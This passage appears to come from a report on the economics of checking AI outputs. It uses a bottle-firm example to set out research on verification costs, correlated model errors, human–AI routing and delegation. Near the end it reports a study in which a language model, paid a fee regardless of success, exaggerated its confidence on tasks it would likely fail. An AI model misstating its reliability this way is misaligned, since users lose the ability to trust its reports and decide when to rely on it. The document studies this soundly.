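In Iyidogan and Ozkes's numerical example, the AI model is wrong 20% of the time. Sellers check more when more of their customers have a lot at stake, but their effort levels off at about 1.97. According to the formulas, this lowers the error rate to about 5% and requires a price of 0.87, including a profit of 0.33. (The paper gives an error rate below 2%, which doesn't match its formula.) At that price, customers with little at stake gain almost nothing from the service. Sellers in the example offer everyone the same contract, so any more checking would drive those customers away. A seller could avoid this limit by offering a more expensive, better-checked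 service to lawyers and doctors.

When errors are rare, reputation is a weaker incentive, just as bonuses are. If the AI model were wrong 2% of the time instead of 20%, a seller would need a profit of about 1.87 per period, not 0.33, to have reason to put in the same effort. Reputation also works only if customers notice errors. A firm that misreads a supply contract may find out only when the other side sues, perhaps years later.

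### Pressure to use AI without checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of checking as the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for a mistake to show, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer may see an error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Experience lowers the cost by helping the expert foresee the outcome, but it also raises the expert's wage.

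Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of doing work with AI to fall faster than the cost of checking it. More and more tasks would then be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm may still use AI for these tasks if its own share of the expected loss is smaller than the cost of a check. The paper calls the resulting harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output passes the available tests and looks valuable until the damage appears.

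Suppose the bottle firm bears only a tenth of the loss from a wrong answer, so L is 40 for the firm and other people lose 360. With an AI accuracy of 0.90, unchecked AI is worth 85 units to the firm and checked AI 84.5, so the owner skips the check. This gains the firm 0.5 units, or about £50, but other people lose an extra 19.7 units on average, or nearly £2,000. If the firm had to pay for the whole loss, the owner would buy the check.

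Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the harm they cause, and expect a market for insuring AI's results. Neither works well if the firm can't afford the damages or nobody can trace the harm to it.

Catalini and colleagues also warn that firms may run out of good verifiers. People learn to recognise errors partly by doing routine work themselves, and AI is taking over that work. The retired purchasing manager can check the contract because he spent years handling similar ones. A firm that gives all such work to AI saves money now, but in twenty years it may have nobody with his experience. They suggest realistic simulations as a substitute.

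Their prediction that the gap between doing and checking will widen is based on assumptions about these costs, not measurements. It is most convincing for tasks that only an experienced person can check. AI can already check some contracts for a few cents, and their model includes AI verifiers that get cheaper as computing power grows. But they also assume that AI verifiers share the blind spots of the AI they check, so cheap checking creates false confidence.

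## When the verifier shares the AI's mistakes or relies on it

In the calculations so far, the lawyer is 95% accurate whether or not the AI got the case right. Suppose instead that she is right on only 70% of the cases the AI gets wrong, but still right on 95% of cases overall. If the AI's accuracy is 0.90, her accuracy on the cases it gets right must be (0.95 − 0.1 × 0.70)/0.9 = 0.978.

Her advice then has two values instead of one. If the retired manager has rejected a wrong answer, it is worth 0.70 × 500 − 430 = −80. If he has rejected a correct one, it is worth 0.978 × 500 − 430 = 59. He rejects a wrong answer in 6% of cases and a correct one in 4.5%, so the verification gain is

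0.06 × (400 − 80) − 0.045 × (100 − 59) − 5 = 12.4,

compared with 19.2 if her errors were independent of the AI's.

The firm would do better not to call the lawyer. More than half of the answers the manager rejects are wrong, so the lawyer's accuracy on rejected cases is 82%, and she needs 86% to be worth her fee. Doing nothing after a rejection gives a verification gain of 14.5. The owner should stop sending rejected answers to the lawyer if she expects the lawyer to get less than about 78% of the AI's errors right.

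The manager may have blind spots in common with the AI as well. If these cut his detection rate from 0.6 to 0.2, and the lawyer's errors are independent again, the gain is

0.02 × 445 − 0.045 × 55 − 5 = 1.4.

If both of them share the AI's mistakes to this extent, the gain is slightly below zero and the owner should skip the check.

### Using one AI model to check another

A cheap way to check an answer is to put the same question to a second AI model and treat any disagreement as a rejection. How well this works depends on how often the two models are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split this probability into two parts. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

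p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first part is what independent errors would give, and the second is the extra overlap. For a question with two possible answers, like the reading of the bottle firm's clause, two models with the same accuracy a give

d = a(1 − ρ) and f = (1 − a)(1 − ρ).

Shared errors therefore reduce wrong rejections as well as right ones, but at the firm's stakes the missed errors matter far more.

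Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the error correlation ρ for nine models from seven families (related models from one developer). The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. ρ averaged 0.39, so nine votes carried as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some shared errors may be defensible readings.

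The correlation was even higher in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation there averaged 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The table applies both figures to a second model that is as accurate as the first.

| Error correlation ρ | d | f | Gain at a = 0.90, before the cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
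| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 35 |
| 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 21 |
| 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 8 |

The last row is a rough conversion because the forecasts were probabilities, not right or wrong answers. Even so, a gain of 8 units is worth having if the check costs a few pence.

Asking more models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At the bottle firm's stakes, replacing the best model with the vote would lose an average of 31 units per case.

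Lu and colleagues found that it helps to choose a verifier from a different model family. Across their 37 models, verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong solution from their own family, and models gained least from checking their own work. One reason self-checking helped least may be that some recent models already check their work while solving a problem, as the Qwen3 models did in 96% of their answers.

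Other results are less encouraging. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no distinguishable difference between same-family and other pairs on rough numerical estimates. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models with shared characteristics did make more similar errors, but so did more accurate models.

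The verifiers in Lu's experiments read the other model's solution, whereas Gorbett's models each judged a claim without any supporting argument. A verifier may be easily convinced by an argument in its own family's style, which would explain why family mattered more in Lu's experiments. The owner should probably choose the most accurate verifier available, and use family to choose between equally accurate ones.

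She can also catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. Depending on the dataset, this check exposed 30–78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. It can't expose an error when both models consistently prefer the false claim to the true one.

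Better AI models make errors that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models tended to contradict themselves, while the stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Part of that drop may be because the verifier and the stronger model are both from the Qwen family, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend.

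The earlier thresholds are based on a fixed detection rate, d, even as the AI becomes more accurate, so they overstate the value of checking a strong AI. Suppose an upgrade raises the AI's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 and cuts the manager's detection rate from 0.6 to 0.3. The AI is then worth 74 units without the check and 73 with it. The firm is better off than before the upgrade, but it should stop paying for the check.

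### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who consults an AI can also overestimate how strongly its agreement supports their judgment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two, it rises to 83.1% if the flags rest on separate evidence, but stays at 6.5% if the AI flagged the same X-ray for the same reason as the doctor. A doctor who takes that second flag as independent confirmation will treat many healthy people.

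Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, and the loss is the square of the error. The quality of information is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The person starts with background knowledge of precision τ₀ and has private information of precision τ_H, while the AI's estimate has precision τ_A. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The expected losses are

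human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

human who uses the AI but neglects the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The second term in the last line is the penalty for overlap. The AI alone does better than the assisted human if τ_A is above

[τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ,

and better than the unassisted human if τ_A is above τ_H. It is the best of the three if it passes both thresholds. The table gives the resulting ranges of τ_A when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1.

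| Overlap λ | Human alone is best | Assisted human is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never | below 2.19 | above 2.19 |
| 0.5 | never | below 1.41 | above 1.41 |
| 0.7 | below 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.06 | above 1.06 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps a person who makes few of the same mistakes. If they share many mistakes, the AI makes decisions worse until it is nearly good enough to replace the person.

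A person who combined the information correctly would never do worse than the AI alone. For example, when the AI's precision is 1.2 and the overlap is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.500 for the human alone, 0.477 for a human who neglects the overlap, 0.455 for the AI alone and 0.442 for a human who allows for the overlap. Amin and colleagues conclude that the case for using AI alone comes entirely from people's misuse of its advice. However, their model leaves out the cost of the person's time. The bottle firm's lawyer may well know something the AI doesn't, but consulting the lawyer may still not be worth the cost of 30 units.

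Amin and colleagues also show that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. They haven't measured overlap in any real setting. At the bottle firm, a manager who only rereads the contract probably overlaps a lot with the AI. He would overlap less if he remembered how this customer had settled earlier orders, because that information isn't in the contract.

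### When advice replaces the checker's own work

Advice can also change how much a checker finds out before deciding. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who sees an AI's advice, chooses how much more information to gather at a cost, and then acts, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient.

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treating |
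|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |

Not treating is worth 0. Without AI, the doctor does some testing. Her decisions are worth 0.36 per patient on average and the testing subtracts 0.24, so her net payoff is 0.12.

Now an AI identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.30, and neither tests nor treats anyone else. Her net payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.30 because she no longer spends anything on tests, but the quality of her decisions falls from 0.36 to 0.30.

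Patients with a mild condition are worse off when the doctor has the AI. According to the model's formulas, she treated about 44% of them before she had it, along with 86% of the severe cases. With the AI, she treats all the severe cases and none of the mild ones. Once the AI has picked out the severe cases, further tests could only identify the third of the remaining patients who would gain a benefit of 1 from treatment, which is too little to justify testing.

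The doctor isn't making a mistake, so whether the AI does harm depends on whose payoff matters. The owner of the bottle firm should care about the payoff minus what she pays for checks. A patient or an employer who cares only about the final decision would be worse off with the AI.

Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there are only two possible states of the world, such as the customer having to pay or not, and the person interprets the advice correctly. With three or more states, decisions can get worse before they get better as advice becomes more informative, and they can also get worse when advice becomes easier to interpret. They recommend that organisations record what people decide and how much testing and searching they still do after they get an AI.

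Blame can make people suddenly abandon their own judgement. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a decision maker who has her own observation and an AI's recommendation, and who cares whether the AI was right as well as whether she was. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her, a mistake she shares with the AI is worth −1, and a mistake she makes by overruling a correct AI is worth −3. There are two possible states, one of which is true 60% of the time, and her own observation is right 80% of the time.

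If the AI is right slightly less than 75% of the time, a decision-maker does best to choose the rarer state only when she and the AI both see signs of it. She is then right 81% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises slightly above 75%, she does best to always copy it, and her own accuracy falls to about 75%. Lagziel and Tsodikovich call this 75% level the dependency threshold.

The drop comes from cases in which the AI points to the rarer state and her own observation points to the more common one. At the threshold, the AI has a 2/3 chance of being wrong in these cases, but overruling it and following it have the same expected value for her. Overruling is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3, and following is worth 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1 = −1/3. Any improvement in the AI then makes following it the better choice, even while its advice in these cases is still probably wrong.

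At the bottle firm's stakes, the six lost percentage points would be worth 30 units. The drop disappears if her payoff depends only on whether she is right, so an owner who can influence the manager's pay or liability should avoid punishing him more for overruling a correct AI than for accepting a wrong one.

### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the person has given their own. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person breaks the tie.

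Berger and colleagues used ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Two were about skin cancer, two about lesions in colonoscopies, and one each about beer reviews, book reviews, fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and rearrests of offenders. They simulated the tree by combining the recorded judgements of people who had worked without AI, and compared its accuracy with that of people who saw the AI's advice before making a final decision. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22–49% of cases.

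The difference arises when the first person and the AI disagree.

| | Share of all cases | Right answers from people who saw the advice | Right answers from tie-breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person correct | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who see the AI's advice mostly stick to their own answer. This protects them when the AI is wrong, but when they disagree, the AI is more often right. In every 100 cases, they settle about 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly, compared with 21 for the tie-breakers.

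Berger and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes or no. When advice contradicted people's own answer, they accepted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates are close, so people weren't good at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Both are also low, which suggests people were too reluctant to change their minds. The tree avoids both problems because the people in it judge only the case. A model built on these two quantities predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

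Some cases are hard for everyone, so working separately doesn't make errors independent, as the tie-breakers' 47% shows. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have been about as accurate when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

The tree can also be worse than acting on the AI's answer alone. If errors are independent and both people have accuracy p, Berger and colleagues' formula implies that the tree is more accurate than the AI only if

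[p/(1 − p)]² > a/(1 − a).

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the people have to be right more than 75% of the time, and if it is right 99% of the time, more than 91%. On the fake hotel reviews, people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so using the AI alone would have been much better. The tree did worse than advice with an explanation in only three of 16 comparisons, all of them on those reviews.

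The second person should be the more accurate of the two, if possible. Compared with getting AI advice, people in the least accurate third gained 17 points when someone from the most accurate third broke the tie, but lost about 1 point when the tie-breaker was only as accurate as they were.

The bottle firm could use the same procedure by asking the manager to write down his own reading of the clause before he sees the AI's, and calling the lawyer if they differ. His detection rate is then his own accuracy, and his false rejection rate is 1 minus that. If he is right 80% of the time, and his and the lawyer's errors are independent of the AI's, the verification gain is

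0.1 × 0.8 × 445 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 55 − 5 = 20.7,

slightly more than the 19.2 from an ordinary check. He would have to be right at least 78% of the time for the change to be worthwhile, or more if he charged extra for reading the contract from scratch. If he were right on only half of the cases the AI gets wrong, and still on 80% of the others, the gain would be about 7.

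## Deciding case by case or by a standing rule

The example so far assumes that the AI is equally accurate on every contract. Suppose instead that it is right on 98% of ordinary clauses, which make up 80% of the bottle firm's cases, and on 58% of unusual ones. Its average accuracy is still 0.90, but 84 of every 100 errors are on unusual clauses. If the owner can tell the two kinds apart, she can act on the AI's answer for ordinary clauses and call the lawyer for unusual ones.

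| Policy | Ordinary clause (a = 0.98) | Unusual clause (a = 0.58) | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked AI | 89 | −111 | 49 |
| Checked AI | 86.6 | −5.5 | 68 |
| Lawyer | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| AI for ordinary clauses, lawyer for unusual ones | 89 | 44 | 80 |

The lawyer's value in the last row is 44 because the firm has already paid 1 unit for the AI's answer. Routing cases this way yields 12 units more than checking everything. The retired manager's fee is wasted on most ordinary clauses, and he misses 40% of the many errors in unusual ones.

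If the lawyer also finds unusual clauses hard and gets fewer than 86% of them right, the owner should leave the bottles in the warehouse instead. Routing would then yield 71 units, still more than 68.

The signal can also be wrong. If it puts a share e of each kind of clause in the wrong group, routing yields 80 − 67e, and checking everything is better once e exceeds about 18%.

The split resembles the one Arbel and Hoffman found between clauses that followed the usual default (94%) and clauses that reversed it (60%). The owner should have the ordinary clauses checked as well, because 94% is below the 0.971 threshold for unchecked AI. In general, she should apply the earlier thresholds to the AI's accuracy on each kind of case, not to its average accuracy.

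*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) similarly describes an organisation choosing which cases to leave entirely to AI, then dividing people's effort among the rest. Using AI for everything and using it for nothing are the two extremes. A person's error rate on a case depends on the effort they spend on it, so handing over the easy cases can also make people more accurate on the hard ones, if they spend the saved time on them.

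### Measuring which cases people should decide

To route cases well, an organisation has to know how accurate people are when they can see the AI's assessment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they last revised in August 2026, call this V(x). Here x is the AI's probability that a statement is true, and V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. Without a person, the AI is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". The best accuracy for a case is therefore at least

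max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

If V(x) is the largest, a person should decide. Otherwise, the AI should.

Hiding some of the AI's assessments might still help, because people may stop trying when they see a confident one. Whether it can help depends on the shape of V. Suppose the AI merges two groups of cases and shows people only the average x. If V curves upwards, accuracy at the average x is no higher than the average accuracy of the two groups, so hiding the difference can't help. Hiding it can help if V curves downwards somewhere.

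This method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability. They must do equally well on a case whether the AI outputs a probability of 0.7 or an equal chance that the probability is 0.5 or 0.9. If this holds, a single experiment in which people see every x is enough to predict how any other policy would perform.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. They used 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of them true, and assessments by GPT-4o without internet access. They adjusted the assessments so that, for example, about 70% of statements assessed at 0.7 were true. Participants could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy.

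In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing x. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But which did better depended on x. When x was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could only guess. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have been right more often if they had copied the AI. V curved upwards, or nearly did, so the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was that confident and show people x in the other cases.

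In September 2024, about 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see x on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people don't see x on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see x | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of x | 73.2% | 72.5% |
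| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the AI's help, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's output on the remaining cases added almost nothing, because that output is not very informative when the AI is unsure. An organisation could therefore get nearly all the benefit by dividing the cases between people and the AI, without having anyone work alongside it.

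The predictions were close, though people without AI did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because statements the AI is confident about are also a little easier for people.

People did worse than the AI when it was confident because they trusted their own findings too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI's assessment would raise it by only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern, so the cause may differ between amateurs and professionals.

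The best policy here maximises accuracy and, like Amin and colleagues' model, ignores the cost of people's time. At the bottle firm's stakes, a lawyer who charges 30 units should decide a case only if

V(x) > max{x, 1 − x} + 30/500,

which means that she must be at least six percentage points more accurate than the AI.

People can add less when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people made every decision after seeing its assessment, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the cases, but would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the model alone. At the bottle firm's stakes, that gain is worth about 2 units per case, while paying the lawyer for 13.9% of cases would cost 4.2.

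There may be even less room for people to improve on Sol's answers, because in a sample of 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, 12 of the official answers were wrong or ambiguous. But V here describes members of the public checking facts. A lawyer reading contracts would have a different V, probably a higher one.

### What makes a confidence signal useful

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right on 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9. Calibration isn't enough for routing. If the bottle firm's AI was right 90% of the time and reported 0.9 for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the owner couldn't tell which answers to take to the lawyer.

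The AI also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This is discernment, which Li and Steyvers (2025) call metacognitive sensitivity in *Beyond Accuracy*. They measure it by the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (the AUC). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A user can often correct poor calibration from a record of past answers, but improving discernment usually requires changing the model.

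Li and Steyvers derive the accuracy of a person who follows the AI when it is confident enough and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Let m be the gap between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong answers, with confidence expressed in log-odds and the gap in standard deviations. If the person is always right with probability h, their combined accuracy is

h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + m)] + a[1 − Φ(r)],

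where r = [logit(h) − logit(a)]/m − m/2, logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The first term covers the cases the person decides, and the second covers the AI's confident correct answers. The AUC is Φ(m/√2).

The formula can include the lawyer's fee if we subtract 30/500 from h, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.89. The table uses this version to compare two AI tools.

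| AI accuracy | AUC | Value if the firm acts on every answer | Value if doubtful answers go to the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 49 | 73 |
| 0.93 | 0.60 | 64 | 65 |

The second tool is better for an owner who never uses the lawyer, and the first is better for one who does. AUC is only a rough guide to a signal's value. The signal that separates ordinary from unusual clauses also has an AUC of 0.86, but it yields 80 units instead of 73 because it groups the errors differently.

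Li and Steyvers tested whether people benefit from discernment in practice. They had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which of four colours was the most common. After answering, each person saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. Everyone did 100 trials with one of five AIs.

| AI accuracy | AUC | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
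| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Without help, people were right 55% of the time. The AI in the last row was no more accurate than they were, yet it helped them more than three of the four more accurate AIs did. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the best they could have done with it was about 0.81, so they used its confidence well. But the researchers set these confidence levels themselves, and 0.99 would be hard for a real tool to reach. The participants also learned the right answer after every trial, which seldom happens in a firm.

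It also matters how well the person can tell when they might be wrong. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers combined people's and AI models' labels for distorted photographs by taking whichever label was more likely to be right, given the confidence attached to it. Some of the less accurate people contributed more than more accurate ones because they were better at judging when they might be wrong. The owner might therefore prefer a lawyer who says when she is unsure about a clause.

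An AI's confidence is also less useful if the AI gains from being used. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself with effort e or pay a fee c to an AI that may fail. If success is worth r, she should delegate when the AI's probability of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r. This is the earlier rule for choosing between unchecked AI and an expert, in the case where the expert is never wrong. The AI earns the fee whether or not it succeeds, so it has a reason to exaggerate its confidence. Its reputation doesn't fully prevent this, because if users believed that every AI was honest, they would blame failures on bad luck and the AI would lose nothing by making a false report.

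Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the AI's role and told it how likely it really was to succeed. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that a user who believed its reports would lose 68% of the gains from delegation. A user who knew how the model exaggerated would still suffer most of that loss, because the reports no longer distinguished easy tasks from hard ones.

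The model also exaggerated its confidence on real mathematics questions. When it reported at least 0.90 confidence, 86.8% of its answers were right if the researchers asked directly, but only 74.0% were right inside the game. At the bottle firm's stakes, acting on such answers would be worth 33 units in the first case and −31 in the second. Most users don't tell an AI that it earns a fee, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use. Still, the owner should test a tool's confidence in the setting where she will rely on it.

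### When users can't see where the AI is weak

Many users have no reliable signal of when the AI is right and know only an average. Gans compares an AI's abilities to a bridge, with pylons where the AI knows the answer and planks where it has to guess from the nearest pylons. Longer planks sag more, meaning that the AI's guesses are less reliable when the pylons are farther apart. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But somebody crossing it spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark that tests each span once therefore makes the AI look more reliable than it is for users.

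In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the correct answers at random points, with an average of λ points per unit of distance. The correct answer drifts unpredictably between these points. For a task between two neighboring points, at distance u from one and v from the other, the AI's expected squared error is uv/(u + v), which is largest in the middle of a long gap. Averaged over all tasks, the expected squared error is 1/(3λ), twice the average across a gap of average length.

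A user gets 1 minus the squared error divided by q, where q is her tolerance for error, and 0 if she doesn't use the AI. Without a signal, she should use the AI only if

R = 3λq ≥ 1.

With a perfect signal, she can limit her use of the AI to cases where the squared error is below q, so it is worth something to her at any R. When R is 1, the AI is worth nothing to a user without a signal. For a user with one, Gans's formula gives a value of 0.34, about a third of the value of an AI that never errs. When R is 0.5, a user without a signal should avoid the AI, while a user with one still gets 0.18.

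Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones would still cover 80% of the distance. A better AI therefore makes smaller errors, but they are no more evenly spread. Developers can also improve the AI where it is weakest. In Gans's model, spacing the same number of known points evenly would halve the average error. As the AI improves, a signal becomes less valuable, because the AI does fewer tasks badly enough for the user to avoid it.

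Real tasks don't lie on a line as they do in this deliberately simple model, but the bottle firm faces the same problem if its contracts differ from those in a benchmark. If half its clauses were unusual instead of a fifth, the AI's accuracy would be 0.78. Using the AI unchecked would then yield −11 units and checking everything would yield about 41, while routing would still yield 66.5. The owner therefore doesn't need to know how common unusual clauses are, provided they can recognise one.

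She could learn from experience where the AI is unreliable, but Gans shows that this can be slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks.

### Asking the expert about part of a case

The owner doesn't have to send the lawyer a whole case. She could have the AI assess every part of it and ask the lawyer about only one or two. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, derive a rule for choosing the parts. In its simplest form, the value of asking an expert about one part is

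(predictive relevance)² × residual uncertainty.

Residual uncertainty is the variance in the expert's judgement that the AI's assessments can't predict. Predictive relevance is how much the final outcome changes with that unpredicted part. A large disagreement between the AI and the expert isn't necessarily a reason to ask the expert. If the AI always overrates customers' willingness to pay by the same amount, the owner can subtract that amount herself. The expert has much more to add if the AI gives every customer the same rating.

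Tan and colleagues applied the rule to peer review, using up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. An AI assessed all ten, and the researchers used the rule to choose three where they would add the human reviewers' judgements. The resulting predictions of a paper's average score were about as accurate as those using human judgements on all ten, with average errors differing by at most 0.013 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Choosing the most important aspects, or those with the most disagreement, worked substantially worse.

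However, a language model extracted the human judgements on three aspects from reviews that people had already written. Tan and colleagues warn that this probably makes the predictions look more accurate than they are.

The rule selected the same three aspects for every paper, so the conference could have adopted them as a standing rule instead of deciding for each paper where to use its reviewers.

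### Handing over a whole class of decisions

A standing rule saves the owner from examining each case, but she has to commit before she knows which cases will arise. The most extreme rule is to let an AI make every decision. Herrmann and colleagues start from a 2021 theorem by Kevin Dorst and colleagues about when this is rational, assuming the AI has the same goals as the person delegating.

The theorem says that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the AI. Total trust means that, for any quantity X and any number t, if she learns that the AI expects X to be at least t, she expects it too:

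E[X | the AI expects X ≥ t] ≥ t.

Suppose total trust fails for some X and t, and she must choose between X and a certain payment of t. The AI accepts X whenever it expects X to be worth at least t, but given that the AI accepts X, she expects it to be worth less than t. She would therefore expect to do better by always taking the payment than by delegating, which is why she needs total trust.

Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world, which could be the two readings of the bottle firm's clause. The owner thinks each is equally likely. The AI gives the first reading a probability of 0.8 if it is true, and the second a probability of 0.9 if that one is true. One option has a utility of 1 under the first reading and −1 under the second, and the other option has the reverse. Either option has an expected utility of 0 for the owner, while delegating has an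 expected utility of 1 because the AI would always choose the right option. She can totally trust this AI, even though it is never certain, because it always gives the true reading the higher probability.

An overconfident AI fails the test. Suppose the AI reports 0.99 for answers that are right 90% of the time. At the bottle firm's stakes, acting is better than doing nothing at any probability above 0.80, so the exaggeration does no harm because the true probability is also above that threshold. If a wrong decision loses 2,000 units, acting is better only above 0.952. The AI would still act because it reports 0.99, and the firm would lose 110 units on average. The owner can therefore delegate the first kind of decision but not every kind.

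The requirement is even stricter if the AI may have different goals. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the owner should then delegate everything only if the AI shares every preference between acts that she would have after learning its beliefs and goals. If they disagreed about any two acts, she could face a choice between just those two, and the AI would pick the one she thought worse. The proof assumes that the AI knows its own beliefs and goals and that the range of possible acts is wide enough.

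Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement. In another of their examples, a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. An adviser will forecast either 60% or 40%. She thinks the adviser is far too cautious, and that rain is certain after a 60% forecast and impossible after a 40% one. If the ticket costs 0.90, she would want to buy it after hearing 60%, but the adviser wouldn't. She should still let the adviser decide, because at prices between 0.40 and 0.60 the adviser's choices are better than those she would make alone, and at other prices they are the same.

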